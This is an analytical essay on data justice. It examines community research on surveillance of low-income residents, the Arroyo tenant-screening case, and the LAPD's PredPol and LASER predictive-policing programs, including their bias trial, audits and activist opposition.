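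In her own research, law professor Khiara Bridges interviewed pregnant women applying for prenatal care under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. *Your Data Is Discriminating...Against You* (Gupta, 2020) reports that the women had to disclose their sexual histories and any domestic violence, and that the clinic could share their answers with other public agencies. Some told Bridges that they had come in only for prenatal care and had received a call from Child Protective Services the next day.

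*Divided We Feel* (Turow, Hennessy and colleagues, 2018) summarizes Bridges's argument as an impossible choice, because a mother who avoids public programs also risks an investigation into whether she can provide for her children.

The questions can cause harm even if the woman answers truthfully, the clinic records her answers correctly, and the child protection agency reads them as written. If the agency then used a model to score families, a statistician could compare false positive rates among those families, but that would not show whether a clinic should ask about a patient's sexual history. The comparison would also leave out women who skipped prenatal care because they had heard about the questions. The data collection itself harms these women, and for some the medical harm could be serious.

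Family separation was a recurring pattern across the three cities. Interviewees connected it with prison, immigration detention, deportation and foster care. Different agencies run these systems under different laws, but they affect families in similar ways, and a parent who has lost a relative to one has good reason to be careful about what she tells the others. A researcher studying only the foster care agency would miss much of that caution, or might mistake it for a lack of cooperation.

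Petty and colleagues also group accounts under "insecurity and targeting". Interviewees described having to use systems they found intrusive and poorly protected, and they believed this happened because they belonged to groups that had historically been exploited and discriminated against. A fairness metric can test part of that belief by measuring whether a system flags one group more often, but it can't measure how safely an agency stores its files or determine whether anyone intended the difference.

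Residents also commonly complained about old records. According to the interim report, people's data stayed with them whether it was "an error or something they have overcome". These two problems need different remedies. A resident can in principle have an error corrected, but a correction won't help someone who really was evicted nine years ago and has paid her rent ever since. She needs a rule limiting how far back landlords can look.

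Our Data Bodies describes a "feedback loop" in which one injustice leads to another. More strictly, the term means a cycle in which a system's output changes the data it later learns from, so a single refused application is not enough to make one. But if many refused applicants ended up in shelters, and a later version of the screening software treated a shelter stay as a warning sign, the earlier refusals would have helped create the pattern that the software found.

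### One record, from a citation to a lost home

A Connecticut case documented by lawyers shows most clearly how a record can lead to a loss. The case has no connection with the project, and Gupta tells it partly from court records. In 2016 Mikhail Arroyo, who was 22, woke from a six-month coma. He had been shocked at the top of an electrical pole and fallen nearly 30 feet, and he could no longer walk, speak or look after himself. His mother, Carmen, asked her landlord to let him move into her apartment. The landlord quickly refused and gave no reason. Mikhail went to a rehabilitation facility and stayed there for more than a year.

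Carmen Arroyo went to the Connecticut Fair Housing Center, which gives free legal help. She and its lawyers learned that the landlord did not know the reason either, because he had relied on screening software from CoreLogic. The lawyers eventually traced the refusal to a 2014 shoplifting citation, an accusation that officials later withdrew. After Carmen Arroyo filed her complaint, the landlord let Mikhail move in.

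| Step | What happened | Model error? | What a fairness metric registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Mikhail received a shoplifting citation in 2014 | No model involved | Nothing |
| Storage | The citation could still count against him about two years later | No model involved | Nothing |
| Sharing | CoreLogic used the citation to screen a tenant | No model involved | Nothing |
| Screening | The software rejected the application | Probably | Differences between groups in rejections or errors |
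| Explanation | The landlord passed on a refusal that he could not explain | No model involved | Nothing |
| Consequence | Mikhail spent more than a year in a facility | No model involved | Nothing |

If the software was meant to identify people likely to commit crimes in the building, rejecting Mikhail was a false positive, since his lawyer says he is incapable of committing any crime. But its designers may have intended it to flag anyone with a record like his, in which case it worked as designed. The landlord would not ordinarily have discovered the mistake, because he cannot observe how a rejected applicant would have behaved as a tenant.

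A statistician could still compare how often the software rejected Latino and white applicants without knowing how the rejected people would have behaved. That comparison matters to a lawsuit like the Arroyos'. Their lawyers argued that the software reinforced discriminatory policies while appearing neutral. Gupta notes that nearly a third of working-age Americans have a criminal record, and that a disproportionate number of them are Black or Latino. When she wrote in October 2020, the case was pending and CoreLogic denied wrongdoing.

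If CoreLogic had adjusted its software to reject equal shares of both groups, it could still have rejected Mikhail without giving his mother an explanation. Upturn's *Response to the FTC's Request for Information on Tenant Screening* says that almost every renter has to pay for a background check, and usually for several. Upturn, which campaigns on technology and civil rights, argues that a report giving the landlord a score or a verdict makes an individual assessment impossible. Upturn's *Housing* describes the underlying criminal, eviction and credit records as error-prone and misleading. The Arroyos' landlord fits Upturn's description, although an advocacy group may well choose the worst examples.

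The case also helps explain how interviewees could want privacy and still want people to see and hear them "as whole human beings", as Petty and colleagues report. Linnet Taylor's visibility pillar covers both wishes. CoreLogic had a two-year-old accusation against Mikhail and apparently took no account of his injuries. A fuller file might have helped him, but only if the family had given medical details to a tenant screening company. A landlord with the authority to overrule the software could instead see the whole person by meeting the applicant and listening. That requires no extra data, but it gives the landlord more discretion, which some will use to discriminate.

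### Testing the interviews against a national survey

Everyone in the group of nearly 135 came from a marginalized neighborhood, so the interviews include no comparison group. They therefore can't establish one of the interim report's strongest claims, that data stays with these residents "far longer than more advantaged groups". The claim could easily be true, since wealthier people can pay a lawyer to clear a record and fewer agencies hold files on them. A researcher would have to follow the same kind of record, such as a dropped shoplifting charge, in both rich and poor neighborhoods and compare how often it came up later.

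The interim report lists "resignation and resistance" among the patterns in the three cities, but resignation is also common nationally. In a 2015 survey that Turow and colleagues cite, 84% of respondents wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 65% had come to accept that they had little. The researchers counted the 58% who agreed with both statements as resigned. So finding resigned people in Detroit does not show that Detroit is unusual, although giving up on controlling advertisers is a milder experience than giving up on a welfare office.

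The national survey that the team promised in 2015 could have provided a comparison. It very probably became *Divided We Feel*, since Turow is the first author, the Digital Trust Foundation paid for it and New America administered the grant. The original plan was to survey low-income adults, but interviewers telephoned 1,499 adults of all income levels between January 3 and February 4, 2018, including 88 whom the survey firm had already identified as having household incomes below $35,000. The five authors all worked in university communication departments, so this part of the project looks much less participatory than the interviews.

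The interviewers described each of seven practices in one sentence, without giving reasons for or against it. Four of the practices mainly affect people with low incomes, and three could affect anyone. Respondents then chose between pairs of feelings, such as pleased or angry.

| Practice | Mainly affects | Pleased | Angry | Threatened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tracks where people use food stamps | Low-income people | 49% | 35% | 27% |
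| Company checks credit history before hiring | Low-income people | 28% | 56% | 48% |
| Police closely monitor people who seem to resemble criminals | Low-income people | 49% | 39% | 36% |
| Apartment owners consult a database of tenants' past behavior | Low-income people | 55% | 30% | 26% |
| Facebook targets ads by interests | Anyone | 35% | 46% | 40% |
| College rejects applicants over social media posts | Anyone | 39% | 46% | 37% |
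| Company monitors work computers | Anyone | 59% | 25% | 20% |

More Americans were pleased than angry about three of the four practices that fall mainly on the poor. The exception was credit checks by employers. Turow and colleagues suggest this may be because many respondents could imagine losing a job that way themselves. More people felt threatened by Facebook's advertising than by a database that can prevent a family from renting an apartment.

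Political views predicted these feelings much better than income did. Credit checks made 69% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans angry, and food stamp tracking left 41% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans "creeped out". People with low incomes were somewhat more negative than higher earners who shared their politics. Politics was still the main predictor even among low-income respondents who said they or close relatives had been through hardships that would have exposed them to these practices.

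This makes it hard to treat the interviewees as speaking for low-income Americans in general. Many people in similar circumstances apparently don't object to these practices, or at least not when a stranger describes them over the telephone. The survey also has weaknesses. Only 11% of the people contacted took part, which is typical for a telephone poll, and reacting to one sentence is very different from losing an apartment. The seven scenarios also don't measure how many people a database has kept out of a home, so the survey can't supply the missing rates. It is more useful to organizers, because it shows they can't assume the public is already on their side.

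A survey funded by the same foundation, Madden's *Privacy, Security, and Digital Inequality*, comes closer to the interviews. It found that most people in households with incomes below $20,000 were acutely aware of a range of digital privacy harms. Many said it would be hard to get the tools and strategies to protect themselves. This supports what residents told the project about worry and insecurity, though people can worry about harms they haven't suffered.

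### Self-reported causes and what they can prove

People in interviews can also be wrong about why something happened to them. If a researcher had interviewed Carmen Arroyo soon after the refusal, Arroyo could have accurately described the application and her son's move to the facility, but neither she nor her landlord could have named the citation. She might have blamed the landlord's prejudice. Other people may blame an algorithm for a decision that a clerk made by hand. Interviews may therefore understate the effect of data systems as easily as they overstate it.

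The choice of interviewees also limits what the interviews can show. A research team that works through organizations helping people after prison or campaigning against police surveillance will meet many residents with records, and many who already have opinions about those records. If 30 of 45 interviewees in one city said they had lost a home because of a background check, it would not follow that two-thirds of the neighborhood had.

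The interviews are still useful. A resident knows best what she gave up and what she stopped doing to avoid giving up more, and agencies have no record of, for example, a clinic visit she never made. When people in three cities with different police forces and welfare offices describe the same bargain, one badly run office is less likely to be the cause. However, the same team conducted the interviews in all three cities and may have listened for the same things.

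Other researchers can also use interviews to decide what to investigate. If a tenant is suspicious about a refusal, a lawyer has a reason to demand the screening report, which can confirm or refute the suspicion. The Arroyo case reached this stage because a legal center had the time to keep investigating. Most of the claims in the interim report are better treated as well-founded leads than as measured effects, especially its statement that data collection is "deeply connected" to insecure housing and lost jobs. The evidence that people exchange data for basic needs is stronger, because benefits programs state openly in their rules what applicants must disclose, and anyone can check this without relying on memory.

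### The *Digital Defense Playbook*

The project did not investigate a single system, so it had no particular contract to cancel or score to switch off. Its main product was *Digital Defense Playbook* (Gangadharan, Saba and Petty, 2018), a workbook for community groups. It is for people working on racial justice, immigrant rights, economic justice and related causes who want to understand how data-based technologies affect that work. The workbook is also meant to clarify the difference between being safe and being secure. For example, a camera in a lobby may make a building more secure, while a tenant whose relatives now avoid visiting feels less safe.

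The team had planned from the start to make a popular education tool, material that helps people learn from their own experience in a group. Allied Media Projects describes how it developed. In 2017, Lewis put together quick tips on data, algorithms and insecurity after reflecting on what interviewees and workshop participants in Charlotte had told her. Saba had spent a year bringing together conversations among the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, the Los Angeles Community Action Network and residents of Skid Row, an area of Los Angeles where many homeless people live. Those conversations led to "Power Not Paranoia", the framework at the center of the Playbook's teaching.

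Listing everyone who holds data on workshop participants may frighten some of them out of claiming benefits they need. The Playbook therefore addresses how people can confront data collection in ways that ease the emotional and physical toll of being profiled, and how they can use conversations about it to build collective strength. It contains guidelines for workshops and group activities, tip sheets, reflections and residents' stories, and it explains technical subjects such as data sharing through analogies and everyday scenarios.

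A facilitator in the invented city could build a session around those two questions. For the first, ten tenants might each list the information they gave to an institution last month, who received it and what they got in return. They would then pin the lists to a wall and draw lines between offices that seem to share records. If eight lists included a water account number, the group could ask the welfare office about it and request the data-sharing agreement to check their guesses. For the second question, the tenants might decide who will accompany a neighbor to an appeal.

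It is harder to say whether sessions like this work. Allied Media Projects calls the tools "tried-and-tested" and reports that when Petty, Gangadharan and Lewis took drafts to an event in 2017, they found that the material resonated with engineers, educators, academics and advocates. This is the publisher's own account of the response, and it does not show whether participants later corrected a record, won an appeal or kept a benefit. A group could easily find out by calling participants six months later, although the Our Data Bodies team would probably say that counting appeals overlooks the trust people built during the session.

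### The project since 2018

The team has changed since the first interviews. InterAccess' *Our Data Bodies* describes a collective of four people of color in the United States, the United Kingdom and South Africa. They call their method "storytelling as research" and have begun building coalitions in South Africa. Petty directed the data justice program at the Detroit Community Technology Project. According to the project and the Detroit Digital Justice Coalition, the project has asked residents about the benefits and harms of the city's open data. Petty later became national organizing director at Data for Black Lives, according to Stanford PACS's *Tawana Petty*.

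The group's 2023 study applied the same approach to Amazon's warehouse and delivery workers. Researchers interviewed 21 current and former workers in partnership with United for Respect, which organizes workers, and Athena, a coalition of worker centers. This time the partners drafted the detailed research questions together. They heard about a scanner that records how fast people work and alerts a manager when they slow down. A low rate can lead to an automated write-up, then a warning, then dismissal. Workers said they skipped meals and put off going to the bathroom to protect their rate, in a building where the walk to the break room can take eight minutes.

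Interviewees also described a divide between mostly nonwhite workers and young white managers. Amazon could equalize write-ups across racial groups and still keep the target that made people skip meals. Workers who wanted to dispute a decision had trouble getting their own task data or camera footage, and some started recording themselves. They expressed the same sense of a "no win" situation that Gangadharan and colleagues had heard in their earlier research on housing and prison reentry.

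Because the workers feared retaliation, the researchers published four composite characters, each combining details from several people, so that Amazon could not identify anyone. One of them, Nia, is injured as a delivery driver and loses her job after asking about paid time off and compensation. Each part of her story may come from a real interview, but a reader can't tell whether any one worker went through the whole sequence, and so can't trace a single case from the scanner to the dismissal.

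## Predictive policing in Los Angeles: a bias trial and a residents' campaign

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local partner of Our Data Bodies, also campaigned against two systems that the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) used to decide where to patrol and whom to watch. One, PredPol, went through a randomized trial. Researchers checked the trial's arrest records for racial bias and found no significant difference between days when officers followed the software and days when they followed a human analyst. The coalition still wanted the software gone, for reasons that didn't depend on that finding being wrong.

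### Boxes and lists

PredPol, short for predictive policing, is software that forecasts where crime will occur. It uses the type, location and time of each crime in a police department's reports to pick out boxes measuring 500 by 500 feet, which officers patrol when they have no calls to answer. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the LAPD first used PredPol in its Foothill area in 2011 and later offered it citywide to forecast vehicle theft and burglary or theft from vehicles.

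*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) gives the formula behind the forecasts. The expected crime rate in a grid cell is a baseline plus a boost for each earlier crime there. Each boost is largest right after the crime and then fades exponentially. The Intercept notes that the method comes from models of earthquake aftershocks.

Suppose a cell's baseline is 0.05 car break-ins a day, and each break-in adds 0.02 to the expected rate, an increase that halves every week. After three break-ins in one night, the expected rate rises to 0.05 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.11 a day. If nothing else happens, it falls to 0.08 after a week and 0.065 after two. The calculation doesn't use the residents' race or income. Police patrol the cells with the highest rates.

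Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) targeted people as well as places. The LAPD designed it with a consulting firm, Justice & Security Strategies, and launched it in the Newton area in 2011, mostly with federal money. Analysts read arrest reports and the cards on which officers record street interviews, picked people to look into, and gave them points. At first a person got five points each for belonging to a gang, being on parole or probation, having any earlier arrest with a handgun, and having any violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the past two years added one point. From 2017, every recent arrest for a violent crime and every recent incident with a gun counted for five. A man on probation, listed as a gang member, with two recent robbery arrests and four contacts would then have had 5 + 5 + 10 + 4 = 24 points.

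The 12 people with the most points in each area became its "Chronic Offenders". Analysts used software from the data-mining company Palantir to produce a bulletin with each person's photograph, address, vehicles and recent contacts with police. Officers could then send the person a letter, check on their parole conditions or knock on their door. The standard bulletin carried a warning that it did not by itself justify a stop or an arrest. For the other half of the program, analysts drew "LASER zones" around clusters of gun crime and kept them for at least nine months, whereas PredPol's boxes changed daily. By the time of the inspector general's review, LASER had reached 16 of the LAPD's 21 areas.

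### How a feedback loop can arise

A feedback loop can form when forecasts use crimes that police discover themselves, because police discover more crime where they patrol more. Suppose people in two invented districts, Eastside and Westside, each commit 100 drug offenses a month. Each month, police record 10 offenses in the district they patrol heavily and 2 in the other. The old records hold 12 offenses from Eastside and 10 from Westside, so the software sends the heavy patrols to Eastside. The totals are 22 and 12 after one month, and 32 and 14 after two. The records seem to confirm the forecast, although people in both districts offend equally often.

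Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated a feedback loop in 2016, using drug arrests in Oakland, California, and the type of algorithm the LAPD had tried. According to Brantingham and colleagues, each arrest in the simulation raised the expected rate in its cell, which would bring more police there and could lead to more arrests. The simulation showed that such a loop was possible, but it couldn't show whether one had occurred.

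Brantingham and colleagues reply that most software of this kind uses crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, so any feedback loop would lead police toward places where people call them. This is a good answer for stolen cars, since an owner notices the theft whether or not a patrol is nearby, but it is weaker in other cases. Police and experts told The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, that departments' data feeds also include incidents that officers report themselves. In Elgin, Illinois, a deputy chief said that arrests at a low-income housing complex, including a handful for trespassing, had gone into the algorithm along with emergency calls. Four agencies used PredPol to forecast drug crimes, although the company advises against doing so.

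Victims also report crime unevenly. The Markup cites federal figures showing that police heard about only 40% of violent crimes and less than a third of property crimes in 2020, and that white victims of violence were less likely to report it than Black or Latino victims. A forecast built on these reports would exaggerate the difference between neighborhoods even if patrols had no effect on the data.

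LASER could create a feedback loop more directly, because a contact with police could add a point to a person's score, and officers were told to look out for people with high scores. "If they don't get stopped, they stop being on the list," Deputy Chief Dennis Kato told The Intercept, adding that he didn't think it was an ideal system. The strength of the loop depended on what counted as a quality contact. The inspector general found no written definition, but LAPD staff said the term meant interviews connected with a gun incident. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five such contacts, but several had between 20 and 45. The loop was therefore probably weak for most people on the lists, though it could have been strong for a few.

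### The randomized trial

Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three LAPD divisions received a daily map with 20 boxes. A random draw decided each day whether they got boxes chosen by the algorithm or by a crime analyst in the division using the department's usual tools. The officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and by 3.5% with the analysts'. These estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm prevented more crime.

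Brantingham and colleagues later examined the arrests from those days. Each pair in the table lists the analyst's figure first and the algorithm's second. The researchers scaled up the algorithm's figures for North Hollywood because it had fewer algorithm days.

| Analyst / algorithm | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 62 / 62 | 82 / 70 | 117 / 117 |
| Arrests in the whole division | 1,016 / 1,092 | 1,614 / 1,531 | 2,840 / 2,702 |
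| Arrests inside the boxes | 33 / 61 | 34 / 57 | 102 / 208 |
| Reported crimes inside the boxes | 221 / 714 | 485 / 1,021 | 993 / 1,937 |
| Arrests per 100 reported crimes in the boxes | 14.9 / 8.5 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

The main test compared the mix of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested under each map. The p-value was 0.70, meaning that if the map made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 70% of the time. The total number of arrests in each division did not change significantly either. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but reported crimes also roughly doubled or rose even more. Arrests per crime were significantly lower in Foothill and about the same in the other two divisions.

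The division-wide test offers limited reassurance because almost all the arrests it compares were made outside the boxes. Boxes accounted for about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days. A separate test of arrests inside the boxes also found no significant difference (p = 0.40). In Southwest, arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 71 to 158, while arrests of white people stayed at 6. Under the researchers' test, this is compatible with chance, but with so few arrests, the test could also have missed a moderate shift.

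People who live near the boxes might care more about the number of arrests than about their racial breakdown. If officers arrest twice as many people on a block and the racial shares stay the same, comparing the shares will not reveal the increase. But total arrests across the division did not rise, so the algorithm seems to have moved arrests from one place to another.

The trial compared two ways of choosing 20 boxes for directed patrols, and it had no days on which officers went without boxes. In Southwest, Black people made up 66% of the arrests counted on analyst days and 67% on algorithm days. The similarity of these figures doesn't show whether 66% was fair. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis gives no guidance on whether arrests are "systemically biased".

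They also point out that arrests are an imperfect measure of other contacts with police. The LAPD has about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only about 24,000 (1.6%) are arrests. The software could have led to more stops and searches without more arrests, although the researchers think this unlikely. A slow feedback loop would also be hard to detect because the two maps alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the crime records could have affected both.

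Two of the three authors had a stake in the result. Brantingham, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Mohler, a computer scientist, co-founded PredPol, according to The Markup. The acknowledgments in their June 2018 manuscript list grants from the National Science Foundation and thank the LAPD for data, but don't mention the company. Readers should have known about the connection, but the study is still worth considering because it prints the counts others need to repeat the tests and warns that pessimism may be justified if a department forecasts from arrests or personal information.

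The Markup reports that PredPol's founders also published a 2018 calculation showing that the algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than white residents. They designed a version that spread its predictions more evenly but was somewhat less accurate. The company didn't adopt it. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, argued that the change would reduce protection for the neighborhoods where people were most often victims of crime. His argument is serious if patrols mainly protect the people around them, but much weaker if residents experience them as a threat.

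### Where the predictions fell

In 2021 The Markup and the news site Gizmodo published the first independent analysis of PredPol's actual output across the United States. Reporters had found the data on an unsecured server through a link on the LAPD's public website. After cleaning, it contained 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies over nearly three years. The fewer white residents an area had, the more likely PredPol was to predict a crime there. In Los Angeles, the neighborhoods with the most predictions were poorer and more heavily Latino than the city as a whole. Even in a mostly white neighborhood in Northridge, the predictions clustered on blocks where almost everyone was Latino.

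This is compatible with the trial's result. Brantingham and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed the mix of arrests compared with an analyst's map, while The Markup examined who lived in the areas where crime was predicted. An analyst and an algorithm could both concentrate on the same Latino blocks. When reporters compared predictions with more than 270,000 arrests in 11 cities, they found that places with many predictions generally had high arrest rates already, which suggests that the software mostly sent officers where they were going anyway. MacDonald replied that the software mirrored reported crime. The reporters did not test the software's accuracy.

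They also couldn't tell whether officers had followed the predictions. In February 2019 an LAPD officer stopped Corey Moses, a Black man of about 40, for smoking in a nonsmoking area near a train station. The stop took place during a period covered by a crime prediction for that location. The officer found a warrant over an unpaid fine for fare evasion, and Moses spent the night in jail. The department didn't answer when The Markup asked whether a prediction had brought the officer to the station.

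Location records from patrol cars suggest that most visits were brief. The inspector general counted 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes in January 2019. About 74% lasted less than a minute, and two-thirds of the boxes received 10 visits or fewer. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility. The inspector general concluded that PredPol's effect on the community seemed limited. But brief visits can still matter to someone who sees several patrol cars in a day, and the LAPD had no data linking officers' actions to the boxes.

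### What the coalition found out for itself

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition formed in 2011 to fight a program in which police kept files on behavior they considered suspicious, such as taking photographs in public. It later campaigned against PredPol and LASER. For its report *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), members requested police records, held focus groups and ran a survey.

Police records were the campaign's most important evidence. The coalition requested documents under California's public records law and sued the department in February 2018. It obtained an October 2017 checklist with instructions for analysts on scoring people and for officers on following up. The Intercept also describes an LAPD document with questions that analysts asked about people in a neighborhood, including whether they were playing chess in the park. A statistician with only the arrest data would not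 have found this evidence, which came from documents rather than residents' memories.

In the focus groups, people from heavily policed areas described constant surveillance. One compared being asked how often they saw police to being asked how many times they saw "a bird in the day". Another felt that officers already knew people's names and friends before stopping them. These accounts describe what it is like to live under many short visits, which the patrol-car data can't capture, but they can't show which program, if either, was responsible.

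The survey is the weakest part. Of 300 respondents, 76% said that police never stopped them, and 2% said that police stopped them 11 to 30 times a week or more. The coalition concluded that a small part of the population bears most police stops. That may well be true, but 2% of 300 is six people, too few for an estimate about a city of almost four million. Some of the six reported several stops a day, so they may have understood the question differently from the others. The respondents came from a range of areas, ages and racial groups, but that doesn't make the sample random.

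### Why the coalition rejects "bias" as the problem

Coalition members argued that the data was racially skewed. They told the Police Commission, the civilian panel that oversees the LAPD, that parole status and gang membership worked as proxies for race, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*. Resist's *LAPD Officials Defend Predictive Policing as Activists Call for its End* reports that members held signs about racist crime data at a commission meeting in July 2018, where coalition member Jamie Garcia called data "a weapon".

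But the coalition did not want better data. According to the Community Resource Hub's page on *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the report seeks neither policy reform nor more "transparency" and "oversight", because the coalition regards policing itself as violent by design. Calling a system biased implies that an unbiased version would be acceptable. The coalition would have opposed the patrols even if PredPol had sent equal numbers to white and Latino blocks. In *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform* (2022), Shakeer Rahman, a lawyer and organizer with the coalition, compares data tools to the water hoses and dogs that police turned on civil rights protesters. He argues that few people think of hoses as harmful, and that they became harmful because of who held them.

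The Algorithmic Ecology is a map of the people, institutions and ideas around an algorithm, and it puts this view into a form that other groups can use. The coalition developed it with Free Radicals, an activist group concerned with science and social justice, while both were working against PredPol in Skid Row. In Broken Pencil, the makers describe turning it into a zine, a small homemade magazine, with a blank map on the back and questions on each page, including who created the algorithm, who benefits from it and what ideologies it upholds.

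For PredPol, a group could fill in much of the map from public sources. Former police chief Bill Bratton had sent a lieutenant to UCLA to look for useful research, and the lieutenant found Brantingham. The National Science Foundation gave more than $1.7 million for the academic work. UCLA Ventures and two executives from a headset manufacturer invested $3.7 million in the company, and the US Justice Department encouraged police to experiment with prediction. A campaign could put pressure on each person or organization on the map. In 2020 more than 1,400 mathematicians signed an open letter that urged colleagues not to collaborate on research with police and singled out PredPol. The signers included 13 people at UCLA.

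Other groups have used the framework in fights over Palantir and bail reform, according to LSE's *Exposing Algorithmic Ecologies*. It is limited as a research method because a map can show that the Justice Department and a university had links to PredPol, but not how much either contributed to a particular stop. Someone who starts by assuming the ideology is present is also likely to find it. These limits may not matter to an organizer choosing targets, but they probably would to a city council deciding what to do about car theft.

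### The inspector general's review and the end of both programs

The coalition, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and LAPD commanders gave presentations on data-driven policing at the Police Commission's July 2018 meeting. In August, the commission ordered a review and the LAPD suspended its list of Chronic Offenders. The inspector general published the review's results in March 2019.

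The findings were damaging, mostly because the LAPD had kept poor records. The database held 637 people, of whom 112 had no points at all, apparently because some areas chose people on officers' informal recommendations and never scored them. Among those with detailed scores, 44% had one recent violent-crime arrest or none, and about half had no gun arrests. Four of the eight areas that the inspector general visited sent letters telling people that police had singled them out. The other four sent no letters, so a person there could be on the list without ever finding out.

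Other findings suggested that LASER affected people less than its critics feared. Almost 30% of the people in the database had no recorded follow-up. When officers tried to find someone for a parole check or other contact, they failed about 70% of the time. The inspector general linked one complaint and one less serious use of force to the program.

The database entry form didn't include race, so the inspector general looked it up for the people still marked as active. Of these, 53% were Latino and 31% were Black, close to the 49% and 34% among people arrested for serious violent crimes. This comparison is a type of fairness metric, and its result depends on the baseline chosen. The list looks proportionate to violent-crime arrests, but the Black share of the list is more than three times the Black share of the city's population, which is less than a tenth. People who doubt that police make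 arrests fairly won't accept arrests as the baseline.

The coalition's own figures are less reliable. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform* says that nearly half the people targeted were Black and that a fifth had no earlier arrests or police contact. The first figure may come from a different set of lists, since the inspector general counted only active cases. The second looks like a misreading. Rahman attributes a similar claim to the inspector general's review, but the review describes people with zero points, who can still have long records.

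Rahman also reports that police killed at least six people in LASER zones during six months of 2016, all of them Black or Latino and four of them teenagers. The inspector general found no serious use of force connected with LASER, but checked only incidents involving people in the database, and so would have missed anyone else whom police shot in a zone. However, the LAPD drew the zones where gun violence was already common, so the killings might have happened without them. To find out, someone would have to establish why the officers were there in each case.

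Evidence that the programs reduced crime was weak. Violent crime fell by 5% inside LASER zones from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% outside them. About half the patrol time credited to the zones came from parked, empty cars, many of them at police facilities inside a zone. According to the Evidence-Based Policing Matrix's *Individuals*, an earlier study by the firm that helped design LASER found that the lists alone were associated with a 2% drop in gun crime, which was not statistically significant. Gun crime did fall significantly in areas that had both the lists and the location-based work.

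The inspector general recommended that the department write clear rules, tell people when they were on a list, let them appeal, and stop requiring a minimum number of names, but did not recommend ending either program. In April 2019 Chief Michel Moore went further and decided to scrap the list program, citing the audit in a memo to the commission. Police Magazine's *LAPD to Dump Program that Uses Data to ID Likely Offenders* (2019) describes him as bowing to criticism in the audit and from privacy groups. The coalition can fairly claim some credit, because it had obtained the documents and put its case to the commission shortly before the commission ordered the review.

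The LAPD used PredPol for another year. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Abolish Carceral Technologies* includes an October 2019 letter demanding that the commission annul a vote that, in the coalition's view, legitimized the software. The LAPD dropped PredPol in April 2020 and told The Markup that it did so because of budget constraints. That explanation is slightly odd because the inspector general had written a year earlier that the department paid only indirect costs for the software, though the arrangement may have changed. The protests and doubts about effectiveness probably made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence that they caused it.

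### Reform and what came next

The same month, the LAPD announced a framework called Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing, promising to measure results and provide accountability. Bhuiyan (2021) reported in *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry* that the framework shared many of the old programs' flaws. PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shifted toward monitoring patrol officers.

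The coalition believes that criticism of one system tends to help police obtain the next. Its essay on reform quotes a 2019 email from Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies predictive policing, suggesting that the LAPD "pivot" toward police accountability. The essay says he proposed a product to another company that need not work differently from the company's predictive software, only be "pitched differently". The essay is equally critical of laws that make police write policies for their surveillance tools. New York City passed one in June 2020, and its supporters were calling it weak within months. Brian Hofer, who runs a reform group, told the LAPD that under the kind of law he proposed, "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected."

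Reformers can answer that an approval process may change or delay a proposal without stopping it, and that people on a police list need protection now. Under the inspector general's proposals, those people would have learned that they were on the list and had a way to get off it. Abolishing the list doesn't stop officers from keeping an informal one, and the areas that ignored the point system show how easily that happens. Brantingham and colleagues add that police might be negligent if they had an accurate forecast and ignored it for fear of possible bias.

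Rahman takes up part of this challenge. He asks what police should use if data-driven policing is dangerous, other than the subjective judgment that data was supposed to replace. He answers that only abolishing the police avoids the choice. Anyone who expects Los Angeles to keep its police department still has to choose between data and subjective judgment, and the trial at least compared the two. The events of April 2020 fit the coalition's prediction well. The coalition now also campaigns against automated license plate readers.

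### Organizers who doubt that more data will help

Some organizers in Los Angeles have become wary of producing evidence at all. *Numbers will not save us* (Crooks and Currie, 2021) describes a 21-year-old youth organizer in South Los Angeles, whom it calls Manuela. Part of her job was to go through police reports and court transcripts and add killings by police to a database. The project drew a lot of press attention because no reliable official count existed. Manuela had mixed feelings about the work because it exposed people to more violence in a community that had already seen a lot of it. Outside groups, including university researchers, also used the data without helping to pay for it. They often left out the victims' names, which for her defeated the purpose.

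Crooks and Currie call this a double bind. Officials may ignore a community that has no data, but collecting data takes time and money away from organizing, and implies that what residents already know is unproven until it is recorded as data. The state often knows about the harm too. Once the evidence is finished, professionals with more training tend to get more use out of it than the people who gathered it.

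As a way out, they propose "agonistic data practices", which use data to mobilize people against an opponent instead of to reach agreement with one. The term comes from the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who thinks that conflict keeps democracy alive and that calls for consensus tend to hide who has power. The Youth Justice Coalition, another Los Angeles group, compiled a dataset of deaths at the hands of police that gives the usual dates and addresses alongside quotations from relatives and witnesses, some of whom dispute the police account. The organizers want to make readers angry enough to join a campaign.

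Data that people choose for its emotional force can also mislead them, as the coalition's figure for people with no earlier arrests shows. Crooks and Currie acknowledge that many right-wing populist movements also practice agonistic politics. They offer a theory with a few examples, and have not measured whether using data this way achieves more than using it in the ordinary way.

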